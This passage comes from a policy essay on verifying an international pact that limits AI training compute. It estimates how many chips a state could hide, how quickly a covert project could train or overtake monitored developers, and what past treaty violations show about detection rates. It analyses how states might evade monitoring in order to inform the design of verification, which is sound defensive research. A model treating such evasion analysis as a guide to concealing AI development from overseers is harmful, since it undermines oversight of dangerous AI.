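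An embargo also does nothing about chips that a country already has. A state with 5,000 H100s would need 19 months to perform 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms improved sixfold each year, it could wait one year and then reach the same capability in about three months of computing, or wait two years and reach it in 16 days. An embargo therefore gives members time to bring such a state into the pact, but they still need to do so.

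Scher and colleagues would offer new members access to AI infrastructure. This should appeal most to countries that want AI for their hospitals and businesses, though less so if they can download good models for free. It offers nothing to a government that wants what the pact forbids.

### Who runs the data centers

Under the nationality principle of international law, a government may also regulate its own companies when they operate abroad. If the United States joined a pact, it could order an American company running a data center in a non-member state to keep records, check what customers were doing and turn some of them away. Unlike an embargo, these orders would affect chips already installed.

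To find out how far this influence might extend, Richardson and colleagues searched public sources on 193 countries and found 775 existing or planned data center projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion. They recorded who would run each one:

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
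| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic operator | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | Negligible | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

Another estimate puts 54 percent of the world's computing capacity inside the United States. If American companies run 48 percent of the rest, Washington has some legal claim over

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76

or about three-quarters of the total. The calculation treats investment as a measure of computing capacity, which is only roughly true because construction costs vary between countries.

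The data also have large gaps. The search ended in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the current building boom. Some governments, especially in China, deliberately underreport their computing projects. Many of the projects without a known operator were still plans, so American companies may turn out to run more of them. But a site that a government wanted to keep secret would not be in the data.

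A legal claim does not guarantee control. The host country also has a claim, because the building stands on its territory, and it could take over the site or forbid the operator to obey foreign orders. Washington would probably have to negotiate with the host, as it has done over access to data that American companies store abroad. Richardson and colleagues also found more than $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator, in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa. Members would have to persuade those governments directly.

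Operators are most useful against a private group or company that rents computing power in a country outside the pact, and least useful against that country's government, which can run its own machines. Nearly all the supercomputers in the study were public projects or partnerships between a government and a company.

But governments often struggle to build such sites. Richardson and colleagues found reports of serious setbacks, such as delays, cancellations or a lack of customers, for 12 percent of all projects and for 36 percent of those in Russia, the highest share of any country. Russia's problems ranged from a lack of resources to regulation. A state under sanctions might therefore need years to build a large data center. A small one would be much easier to build, and may soon be all that an older capability requires.

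## How far a hidden project could get

A large state could hide far more chips than a cartel could buy. Estimates of the number it could hide range from ten thousand to nearly three million H100-equivalents. Even ten thousand could exceed the strictest proposed limit on training within three days, but overtaking the rest of the world would take far more.

### Estimates of hidden compute

The most detailed estimate comes from a supplement on covert projects by AI Futures, which wrote Plan A. AI Futures considers a Chinese effort to divert chips that starts a year before the deal, and assumes that China does this competently and the United States carries out its side of the plan just as competently. China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent interval) before the United States had unambiguous evidence of a violation. The scenario has about 200 million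 H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median was reportedly 1.5 million, without accounting for the chance that monitors find the project later.

That median is about as much compute as Colossus 2, the largest data center of 2026. If chips in 2029 were five times as fast as an H100, China would have to hide only 300,000 of them to match it.

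*Introducing Plan A* explains why the team expects so few chips to go missing. Most are in giant data centers that are hard to hide, and monitors could trace the rest through the customer records of companies like Nvidia and TSMC. The essay says this would locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. It then treats the missing 1.5 percent as a share of China's stock, although the supplement's range is a share of the world's. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique from the research organization Forethought, puts China's share of world compute before the deal at 8 percent, or 16 million H100-equivalents. Hiding 1.5 percent of that would give China only 240,000, but the supplement's median of 1.5 million would be 9 percent of China's stock, and the top of its range more than 17 percent. Monitors who found 98.5 percent of the world's chips could therefore still miss nearly a fifth of China's.

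In *Plan A*, a post on what needs further work, Larsen (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, admits that many on the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain.

A researcher at MIRI guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under a halt, while stressing that nobody knows. This looks much lower than the Plan A estimate, but most of the gap comes from the date. The world had roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a ninth of what the scenario expects in 2029. As shares of the total, the two estimates overlap almost completely:

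| Source | H100-equivalents | Share of world stock | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures | 200,000 to 2.8 million | 0.1 to 1.4% (2029) | Chips that China diverts in the year before a deal |
| MIRI | 10,000 to 500,000 | 0.05 to 2.3% (2025) | All chips that monitors miss |
| Epoch AI | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 1.3 to 7.3% (2025) | Chips smuggled to China through 2025 |

The last row covers something that has already happened, and Epoch AI's median estimate for it is 660,000, about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's total compute. Indictments and investigative reports account for nearly 300,000 of these. The remaining 360,000 or so would be 1.6 percent of the world's stock, slightly more than AI Futures thinks a competent Chinese effort could divert under its plan.

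The comparison doesn't refute the estimate, because the smugglers had several years and faced much looser controls than Plan A would impose. But a covert project could start with the smuggled chips, many of which would still be in China when a pact began, while the sellers' records would list them as being somewhere else.

### From chips to a training run

100,000 H100s, each running at 40 percent of its full speed of 990 teraFLOP (9.9 × 10^14 operations) per second, would perform about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP a day.

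The table shows how long different hidden stocks would need for a run of 10^26 FLOP, and for one of 5 × 10^26, which one estimate gives as the size of the largest runs so far:

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 292 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 146 days |
| 500,000 | 6 days | 29 days |
| 1.5 million | 2 days | 10 days |

According to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and on current trends there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027. A project with 100,000 hidden chips could therefore repeat a recent frontier training run in a month. With 500,000 chips, the top of the MIRI researcher's guess, it would take less than an hour and a half to pass 10^24 FLOP, the threshold at which MIRI's ban begins.

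These times assume that the chips are in one place or have very fast links between them, and that the developers know what they are doing and get the run right the first time.

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the number of chips concentrated in one laboratory matters more than a country's total. China could have fewer chips than the United States and still match the leading American runs, which at the time used about 100,000 chips, if it put enough of them in one laboratory. CSIS compares this to nuclear deterrence, where a country can manage with fewer warheads than its rival. The paper is about export controls, but the same reasoning applies to a hidden project.

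That is a good argument about catching up with a fixed frontier, but it is weaker if the frontier keeps advancing, because developers also need chips to find out what to train next.

### Repeating a run and overtaking the world

A developer divides its chips among experiments, AI agents that do research, and the final training runs. A project that copies a known model can skip most of the experiments, but one that wants to build something new has to run them, in competition with developers that have more chips.

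In the branch of Plan A in which China cheats, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has 200 million, about half of which are used for AI research. *Introducing Plan A* concludes that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. One reader worked out from the scenario's charts that the project would reach superintelligence in about 2044, and asked why it would take over ten years to do what an open race would have done in one.

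The team's answer is that it has too few chips. Larsen gives its best guess that a developer with a tenth of the compute would go through an intelligence explosion six times more slowly, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8. (An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI takes over AI research and progress becomes much faster.)

The reasoning goes like this. A developer that loses nine-tenths of its chips trains its models a tenth as fast, so at first it also advances a tenth as fast. It recovers some of that speed by finding better algorithms. But it has fewer chips for experiments, and to reach a given capability it needs better algorithms than a rival with more chips would. Each improvement is also harder to find than the last. In a simplified version of the model, the result is

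slowdown = k^((a + d) / (1 + d))

Here k is the factor by which the developer's compute falls short, a measures how much research depends on experiments, and d measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find. The modelers assume that cutting experiments tenfold cuts research 2.5-fold, so a is 0.4. The sixfold slowdown corresponds to a d of about 1.7. The slowdown would be 2.5-fold if improvements never got harder to find, and would approach tenfold if they got harder extremely fast.

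Suppose that the leading company in an open race would have 20 million H100-equivalents for research, and would need 16 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to superintelligence. The 16 months come from one run of the team's model, and the 20 million is simply a fifth of the research compute in the scenario. A hidden project that started from the same point would then need:

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Shortfall in compute | Slowdown | Time to superintelligence |
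|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 40-fold | 18-fold | 23 years |
| 1.5 million | 13-fold | 7.5-fold | 10 years |
| 2.8 million | 7-fold | 4.6-fold | 6 years |

With 1.5 million chips, Larsen's range for the slowdown gives 5 to 14 years, so "more than a decade" is a reasonable reading of the model but not a safe lower limit.

The project also has to beat the monitored developers, who keep advancing. Under Plan A, their AI reaches the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s and superintelligence in 2040. A hidden project that reached superintelligence in 2044 would have gained no lead by breaking the agreement.

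### What could shorten the decade

The calculation leaves out outside help, but Plan A would give the hidden project a lot of it. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a sympathetic essay on the plan from Planned Obsolescence, says that roughly anything one AI researcher can see, everyone would be able to see, including training code, model designs and the curves that show how performance grows with compute. Anyone could also run the experiments that company researchers run. Only the weights, customer data and a few other secrets would stay protected. A covert project could therefore read the results of experiments that it could never afford.

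A hidden project could also use banned methods. Under Plan A, companies may research new algorithms but must publish them, and regulators then decide which are too dangerous to use. Forethought points out that banned techniques accumulate for as long as the agreement lasts, and that a cheater could start using them almost at once.

The Plan A team replies that algorithms leak, unlike chips, so the parties should hold back algorithmic progress and let capability grow mostly through more compute. Critics commenting on AI Futures' announcement doubt that having to share results would discourage research enough, since companies would still profit from using a discovery first. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, has accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulators. If they failed, a covert project would benefit from the faster algorithmic progress along with everyone else.

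Stealing the weights of a leading model would help a project even more, because it would not have to train one and could use its chips to run and improve the stolen model. Larsen lists as open questions whether the parties could tell early on if weight theft is preventable, and how much a project could gain by distilling a lawful model. In the scenario, the parties quickly become confident about their defenses and resume development in January 2030. Larsen says that they could stay paused if they weren't confident, but that the plan depends on their eventually agreeing whether theft is possible.

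A larger disagreement is over how much AI researchers could achieve with a fixed number of chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that once AI can do all AI research, algorithms could become between a million and 10^16 times more efficient before reaching their limits, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates. Even a million-fold gain would far exceed the hidden project's 400-fold disadvantage. If the estimate is right, 500,000 chips would be enough to build models far beyond today's, and only the time needed would be uncertain.

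How far a hidden project could get depends partly on whether researchers can recognize a good algorithm in a small test. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* explains that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is less likely if the most important advances show their value only at large scale. In that case, a shortage of chips would limit a hidden project long before a shortage of ideas did. If small tests are enough, the project could do most of its research on a modest cluster. Barnett's list of past innovations is some evidence that small tests are enough.

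Some critics think that the next big advance will come from researchers working with toy models and will not resemble today's methods. They compare chips with human brains, which by one rough estimate perform about 10^15 operations per second, much the same as an H100. If somebody found an algorithm that used a chip as efficiently as people use their brains, 1.5 million hidden H100s could do the thinking of 1.5 million people around the clock. Nobody knows how to write such an algorithm, and estimates of the brain's computing power differ enormously, but calculations based on current methods can't rule it out.

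### How advanced AI is when the pact begins

The Plan A team thinks covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal came after AI could automate coding. A cheater would then begin with copies of an AI that could do much of the research, and would have fewer discoveries left to make. The scenario places the deal in 2029, a year before companies would have fully automated AI research, and the team thinks an earlier deal would be even better.

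In the team's model, the effect of a pact to stop compute growth depends heavily on when it starts. In one run, coding is fully automated in 2030 if nobody intervenes. Stopping the growth of the world's compute at the start of 2027 would delay that by about nine years, to 2039. Stopping it at the start of 2029 would delay it by only about a year, to March 2031, because by then developers would have nearly all the chips they needed.

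AI could easily be more capable by the time of a real pact than the scenario assumes, even if the pact came at an earlier date. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development. The MIRI researcher wrote that AI was not yet driving progress, but gave the possibility that it soon would as one of the main reasons to reach an agreement quickly.

### Worn-out chips and the risk of a long project

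Chip failures could slow a hidden project that lasts ten years. MIRI expects the number of unmonitored chips to fall as they burn out, but knows of no good estimate of how long they last. One participant in the Plan A debate suggested that most fail after about five years of use. If chips failed at a steady rate and lasted five years on average, a stock of 1.5 million would shrink to about 550,000 after five years and 200,000 after ten. The project could run its chips less hard, which would slow its progress, or keep smuggling in replacements, which would risk detection with each shipment.

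A longer project also gives monitors more chances to find it. In the payoff model used earlier, a 10 percent yearly detection rate would give them a 63 percent chance of finding a ten-year project, and a 50 percent rate would raise that to more than 99 percent. In the scenario, better lie detectors and verification tools that protect privacy make the parties very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. The team is less sure that monitors would find a project of that size without these inventions, but thinks they probably would.

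A state that only wanted to reproduce a known model could finish in a month or two. Chip failures and slow investigation by monitors would do little to stop a project that short.

### When the monitored world grows, stops or shrinks

The same hidden chips are worth more under some pacts than others. Under Plan A, monitored compute keeps growing. Forethought calculates from the plan's figures that it would increase about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. The table applies this growth to the 200 million H100-equivalents that the scenario starts with, and compares it with a freeze and with a pact that destroys 95 percent of all chips:

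| Pact | Monitored H100-equivalents | Monitored chips for each hidden one, if 500,000 are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A, at the start | 200 million | 400 |
| Plan A, 2033 | 20 billion | 40,000 |
| Plan A, 2040 | 2 trillion | 4 million |
| Freeze | 200 million | 400 |
| Destruction of 95 percent | 10 million | 20 |

Under the halt that Scher and colleagues propose, the cheater would be in a stronger position than even these ratios suggest, because the hidden project would be the only one in the world doing frontier training.

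Some participants in the debate would go further and dismantle the supply chain, including chip factories and lithography machines. They think rebuilding it would take 10 to 20 years, so the race would not restart at once if the pact collapsed. In a reply, AI Futures grants that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but raises the problem of hidden chips. A covert project with 100,000 of them would gain little under Plan A. In a world without a chip industry, it might spend the 2030s making its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient. By 2040, it might be a few years from automating AI research while everyone else was still negotiating.

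Defenders of dismantling answer that the project could not replace its broken chips, and that even a very capable AI would need factories, robots and more computers to turn its intelligence into power. They add that in a world that had given these up, other states would notice someone building them. Under Plan A, the factories, robots and computers would already exist. A cheater who secretly built a smarter AI on a few hidden chips could try to seize a small part of the monitored compute and run the AI there. Growth would make the hidden chips less useful by themselves, but it would also give the cheater more to seize.

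The monitored chips are dangerous even if there are no hidden ones. Forethought calls them "dry tinder". It interprets the plan's figures to mean that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. One that would have lasted a year in 2030 would last two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A party that broke the pact in its declared data centers might complete an intelligence explosion before the others had agreed on what was happening. Plan A therefore makes it less important to find every hidden chip, and much more important to monitor the declared ones continuously.

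Forethought leans toward the opposite design, in which the parties stop adding chips and let algorithms improve slowly. This avoids building up a stock of chips that could fuel rapid progress. The parties could also switch to adding chips later, whereas few governments would agree to destroy data centers they have built. But better algorithms would leak to covert projects. To limit this, Forethought suggests tightening security, favoring algorithms that work well only on very large clusters, and writing software that runs badly on any hardware but the lawful developers' own. Forethought is unsure which design is safer, and thinks the Plan A team is also unsure.

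Under a freeze or a halt, the parties would also have trouble judging what a hidden project might have achieved, because nobody would be working at the frontier lawfully. MIRI discusses a "shadow project", in which international authorities do the forbidden research themselves, under close supervision and with only as many chips as they think a cheater has. Its researcher is torn over whether this would be a sensible security test or a way for the authorities to cause the disaster they are trying to prevent. The authorities would also have to decide how many chips to use. In the simplified model above, a project with 500,000 chips would progress 21 times as fast as one with 10,000.

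## What secret programs under earlier treaties show

The detection rates in the payoff model have so far been invented. Earlier treaties provide some real ones, because several governments and companies secretly broke them and others eventually found out. Four well-documented cases are the Soviet biological weapons program, the uranium enrichment programs in Iraq and Iran, and the production of a banned gas by Chinese factories.

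### The Soviet Union's biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its parties to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. States signed it in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It has no inspections. Britain's draft included on-site verification and a ban on research, but the United States and the Soviet Union dropped both when they negotiated the final text, as Leitenberg explains in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014).

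At the end of 1971, a few months before signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its existing biological weapons program. Nobody has established why. Leitenberg interviewed Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the decision was not influenced by an American deception, in which a double agent falsely told Soviet intelligence that the United States was secretly continuing the program it gave up in 1969. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes the standard history, which Leitenberg co-wrote and which, after 900 pages, leaves unsettled what the weapons were for and whom the Soviet Union meant to attack. If historians can't work out what the Soviet Union hoped to gain, a verifier should not expect to estimate a rival's G very well in advance.

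The program had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, including seven or eight plants that could start making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. Many sites belonged to Biopreparat, an organization founded in 1973 that also made drugs and vaccines. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat*, its staff split their work about evenly between weapons and cures.

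Without inspectors, other countries could rely only on their intelligence services. In 1979 anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk. President Boris Yeltsin later admitted that an accident at a military laboratory had caused the outbreak, according to the Jamestown Foundation. But the breakthrough came only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. By then the Soviet Union had been violating the convention for more than 14 years.

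The program continued after it was exposed. American and British leaders and diplomats raised it with Moscow as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991, and Mikhail Gorbachev, who knew about it, denied that it existed. Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. That September, a Russian deputy foreign minister said the work had continued until March (Los Angeles Times, 1992), but Washington and London believed it was still going on. Russia agreed to let them visit its military laboratories, then obstructed talks on arranging the visits until the talks ended in 1996. Three of the laboratories were still closed to foreigners in 2014 (Leitenberg, 2014).

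Of the four cases, this one gives the least hope that great powers will keep an AI pact. The Soviet Union signed while it was expanding the forbidden program, and proof of the breach did not make it stop. However, nobody was inspecting the program, so the case is not evidence that inspections fail. The Soviet Union also gained less than it might have. In 1990 its stockpiles still contained only strains that had not been genetically modified, and it could not deliver them to any part of the United States except Alaska.

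### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons in 1969. States that join without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any, and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. Iraqi officials later said they had begun a secret program because Israel bombed their Osirak reactor in 1981. Davis and Kay, who were among the inspectors who went to Iraq in 1991, are cautious about this explanation. They write in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that Iraq's real intentions for the reactor remain unknown.

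Before the Gulf War, inspectors visited Iraq's nuclear research center at Tuwaitha twice a year to check declared material. They saw only the buildings that Iraq had declared, which took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). The IAEA had the right to request special inspections elsewhere but had never used it, and its directors' policy was not to work with intelligence agencies.

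Elsewhere at Tuwaitha, Iraqi engineers were learning to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the type that can fuel a bomb. Their method used huge magnets. The United States had used it during the Second World War and then abandoned it, and foreign experts gave little thought to anyone reviving it. Davis and Kay estimated that the whole program was worth $5 billion to $10 billion and employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Its main enrichment plant, at Tarmiya, would have made enough uranium for one or two bombs a year. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, 8 of the plant's 70 planned machines were running, and Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb.

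After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required it to declare all its weapons programs and let inspectors go anywhere. The first team arrived in May 1991. Iraq claimed that Tarmiya made electrical transformers, but inspectors noticed that its power supply was far too large for that. During their visit, an engineer fled the country and described the project, and reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up and moving large metal discs.

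On 28 June inspectors arrived without warning at a military camp, where guards refused to let them in. Some climbed a water tower and saw about a hundred trucks leaving through the back. Others drove after the convoy and, while Iraqis fired at them, photographed the magnets it was carrying. On 7 July Iraq declared its enrichment work, along with nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported.

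Inspectors with the right to go anywhere in Iraq exposed in eight weeks what nine years of routine visits had missed. They had unusual advantages, including a defeated government and a defector. Even so, Iraq concealed a plan for a crash program that it had begun shortly after invading Kuwait in 1990. It told the IAEA about the plan only in August 1995, after General Hussein Kamel had left the country.

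Iraq's success in hiding the program casts doubt on two assumptions in earlier sections. The first is that a site with 100,000 H100s would be conspicuous because it needs about 130 MW. Tarmiya had a 175 MW substation, but analysts did not understand what the site was for. When they noticed it during the war, they thought it might be a missile factory or a different kind of enrichment plant. Satellites have improved greatly since then, but monitors can still see a building without recognizing its purpose.

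The other assumption is that each person in a secret project has a 0.2 percent chance per year of telling an outsider. Even if Iraq's program had employed on average only a tenth of its final workforce, that rate would have produced about five leaks a year. Thorne mentions press speculation before the war but no hard information. Evidently, either people who fear for their families talk much less than that rate implies, or nobody acts on what they say.

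The discovery led to the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA introduced in May 1997. A state that accepts it must declare more of its nuclear activities, such as the manufacture of relevant equipment. Inspectors can visit the declared sites at 24 hours' notice and, with some exceptions, take environmental samples anywhere in the country. But states can decline to sign, and many have.

### Natanz and Fordow

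Iran had the same basic duties as Iraq. Until February 2003, its agreement required it to tell the IAEA about a new nuclear facility only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, so it could lawfully spend years building one in secret. It could not lawfully import or process uranium without reporting it.

In August 2002, according to Bellona, the media reported that Iran was building two secret nuclear sites, which an opposition group had exposed. In October the IAEA asked to visit them, but inspectors did not go until the following February. At Natanz, they found a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, and a larger plant planned for more than 50,000. Iran said that the enrichment was for nuclear power and that it had never tested a centrifuge with uranium, according to the IAEA's June 2003 report, *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement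 in the Islamic Republic of Iran*.

Inspectors disproved the second claim by accounting for Iran's uranium and analyzing dust samples. Iran had imported a ton of uranium gas in 1991 without reporting it, and 1.9 kilograms were missing. Iranian officials blamed leaking valves. Inspectors also asked to take samples at a workshop in Tehran that had made centrifuge parts. Iran refused at first but relented in August 2003, and the samples contained particles of enriched uranium that matched nothing it had declared. Iran said the particles came from imported parts. In October it admitted that it had used the missing gas to test centrifuges at the workshop and had been developing centrifuges for 18 years, as the IAEA's November report of the same title describes.

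That report found no evidence so far that the undeclared work was part of a weapons program. In 2007 American intelligence agencies judged that Iran had run such a program and halted it in 2003.

Other countries discovered the second site at a much earlier stage. In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders announced that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Fordow, on a military base near Qom. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant four days earlier, reportedly because it had learned that other countries knew. The plant would hold about 3,000 centrifuges. According to Crail's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed*, American officials thought this was too few to make commercial fuel but enough for "a bomb or two" a year. Iran said it wanted a reserve plant in case someone bombed Natanz.

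Inspectors visited in October and found that Iran had not yet installed any centrifuges. Iran planned to open the plant in 2011, so the detection was timely, but it was also slow. Commercial satellite images showed construction from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009). American agencies had known about the site for several years but were not highly confident until 2009 that it was for enrichment. That delay was tolerable because the plant took years to build, but an AI project could train a model in a month or two once its chips were running.

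Fordow also fits the earlier argument that a cheater chooses the route that monitors watch least. American officials reasoned that inspectors at Natanz would easily notice an attempt to make bomb material, so Iran would want to make it somewhere else.

Iran suspended enrichment in November 2003 but later resumed it, and it did not comply with most of the demands the Security Council made between 2006 and 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). Under a July 2015 deal, it accepted restrictions and gave inspectors more information. The United States later withdrew from the deal, Iran expanded its program again, and Israel and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

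### CFC-11 in eastern China

CFC-11 is a gas that destroys the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, in force since 1989, countries had to end production for nearly all uses by 2010. Governments report their own production, and scientists separately measure the gas in the air.

Companies broke this rule for ordinary commercial reasons. Manufacturers use CFC-11 to make bubbles in insulating foam for buildings and appliances. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, obtained evidence that 18 companies in 10 Chinese provinces were using it. Traders told the group's investigators that most of the industry preferred CFC-11 because it was cheaper and made better foam. No company stood to gain much, but each probably saw little chance of being caught, and competitors that obeyed the law had higher costs. An AI agreement could face the same problem if a forbidden training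 method were cheaper than the approved ones.

In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that global emissions of CFC-11 had risen when they should have been falling. Measurements at remote stations could show the total but not the source. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used measurements from two stations much closer to factories in eastern China, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. The level of the gas jumped whenever polluted air passed over the stations, and the jumps got bigger after 2012.

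The researchers then used weather data to simulate how plumes of pollution travel and compared the results with the measurements. They explain in Dialogue Earth that the emissions came mainly from in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which was 40 to 60 percent of the global increase, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* (2019).

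China had already closed some illegal plants and stepped up enforcement after the campaigners' report of July 2018. As a result, global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, or 26 percent, between 2018 and 2019, returning to roughly their 2008–2012 level. Much of the illegal gas, somewhere between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes, was still trapped in foam and other products and will escape over time.

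Few examples support optimism as well as this one. Nobody needed permission to enter China to collect the evidence, the factories could not keep the gas out of the air, and the violation had largely stopped a year after its discovery. It helped that the violators were companies and that their government was willing to act against them.

The method has limits even for gases. Part of the global increase remains unexplained, and The Conversation (2019) reports gaps in the network of stations that can locate regional sources. Old refrigerators and foam leak CFC-11 too, so scientists have to estimate how much of what they measure is new.

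Legal exceptions also make violations harder to prove. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* used about 12,000 air samples to estimate that the region emitted 7,600 tonnes a year of carbon tetrachloride, another phased-out gas. But factories are still allowed to use it as a raw material for other chemicals, so the emissions alone do not prove a violation.

### About one discovery per ten years

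The cases give a rough estimate of h, the yearly detection rate in the payoff model:

| Hidden activity | Began | Came to light | Years hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 1975, when the ban took effect | 1989 | 14.5 | A defector |
| Iraq's enrichment program | 1982 | 1991 | 9 | Inspections after a lost war, and a defector |
| Iran's centrifuge program | 1985 | 2002 | 17 | An opposition group |
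| Fordow | 2006 | 2009 | 3 | Intelligence agencies |
| CFC-11 production | About 2013 | 2018 | 5 | Air measurements |

Five discoveries in 48.5 years of hidden activity is a rate of about 0.1 a year, a fifth of the 0.5 used in the first examples. At that rate, monitors would have only a 10 percent chance of finding a one-year project. A cheater who would gain 100 from success and lose 50 if caught would be deterred only if the project took at least 11 years.

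The true rate for such treaties could be lower, because the sample contains only activities that somebody exposed, but the rate for a well-designed AI pact could be much higher. The three longest cases began under rules that provided for either no inspections or inspections of declared material only. Foreign agencies were already watching Iran closely when it was building Fordow, and they exposed the plant in about three years.

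Routine treaty inspections made none of the five discoveries. Inspectors were essential afterwards, when they turned suspicions into evidence that other governments would accept. A pact that paid for inspectors but had no way to receive and check tips from defectors, scientists and intelligence agencies would repeat the IAEA's mistake in Iraq.

### The record of nuclear verification

Nuclear treaties as a group have a better record than a few dramatic failures may suggest. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest widely used verification system for each kind of treaty has had no known major failure. Each system faced at most a few known attempts at a serious violation and detected all of them.

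The strongest system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons combines ordinary safeguards with the Additional Protocol. Baker counts the three treaties with extensive inspections as the strongest for monitoring arsenals. Those treaties also required each side to share data about its missiles. The strongest system for detecting nuclear tests is a worldwide network of about 300 sensor stations, which detected all six of North Korea's known explosions.

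The IAEA designed its older, weaker safeguards to watch declared sites, and they missed major violations. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while those safeguards were in use. Still, no state is known to have acquired a nuclear weapon while it was a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty; North Korea announced its withdrawal first. No state has tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under safeguards in about 50 years. Inspections seem to have worked at declared sites, and states that cheated did so elsewhere.

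Baker cautions that the Additional Protocol is "nearly untested" against secret facilities, because Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons program while the protocol was in force there. The IAEA found traces of undeclared activities in Iran but could not establish the details. The agency also depends heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to find suspicious sites, and it can take years to resolve a suspicion. In 2021 it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states under the full system had undeclared nuclear activities.

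The Russian missile case is also ambiguous. The United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile 26 years after the treaty took effect. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate, but the timing of the accusation makes it hard to be sure.

### Breaches that nobody has found

A perfect detection record is weaker evidence of good monitoring than it seems. Suppose ten states cheat and monitors catch five. If the other five never come to light, the public record will show a detection rate of 100 percent, even though monitors missed half the cheaters.

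A missed violation becomes known only if something else reveals it, such as a defector or a change of government. Baker gives two reasons to think few nuclear secrets remain. Governments want nuclear weapons partly for deterrence and prestige, which require others to know about the weapons. New leaders also often reveal what their predecessors hid, as happened in South Africa.

If every missed violation had an even chance of coming to light later, three of them would all have stayed hidden only one time in eight. So there probably haven't been many, but one or two would not be surprising. A perfect detection record is also weak evidence that monitoring works if there have been few attempts to cheat. Monitors who catch only half of all cheaters have an even chance of a perfect record after one attempt.

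Baker's first reason applies less to AI. A government that wanted its model to deter an attack would have to reveal it, but one that used its model to speed up research or break into computers would gain more by keeping it secret. Some violators might therefore hide their AI programs for as long as they liked.

### How AI compares

Here are the features that made these violations easier or harder to detect, with their equivalents for AI:

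| Feature | Soviet biological weapons | Enrichment in Iraq and Iran | CFC-11 | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible facilities | Dozens of sites that resembled drug and vaccine plants | Large plants, but analysts took years to identify them | Ordinary chemical and foam factories | Large data centers are visible, small ones look like other buildings |
| A trace nobody can hide | None reliable from a distance | Uranium particles, if inspectors can take samples | Gas that spreads through the air | Heat and power use, which many other buildings share |
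| Ease of copying | Germs multiply | Enriched uranium does not | Factories have to make every tonne | Anyone with the file can copy a model |
| Civilian use | Medicine and farming | Nuclear power | Insulation | Almost every industry |
| Time from breach to advantage | Years of research, then up to a year to produce large quantities | About a decade | Immediate savings | A month or two to repeat a known model, possibly years to build a new one |

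The best argument for optimism is that AI chips, like enriched uranium, are hard to make, and the forbidden project cannot go ahead without them. Baker thinks that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable difficulties of verifying rules on large-scale AI training would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed.

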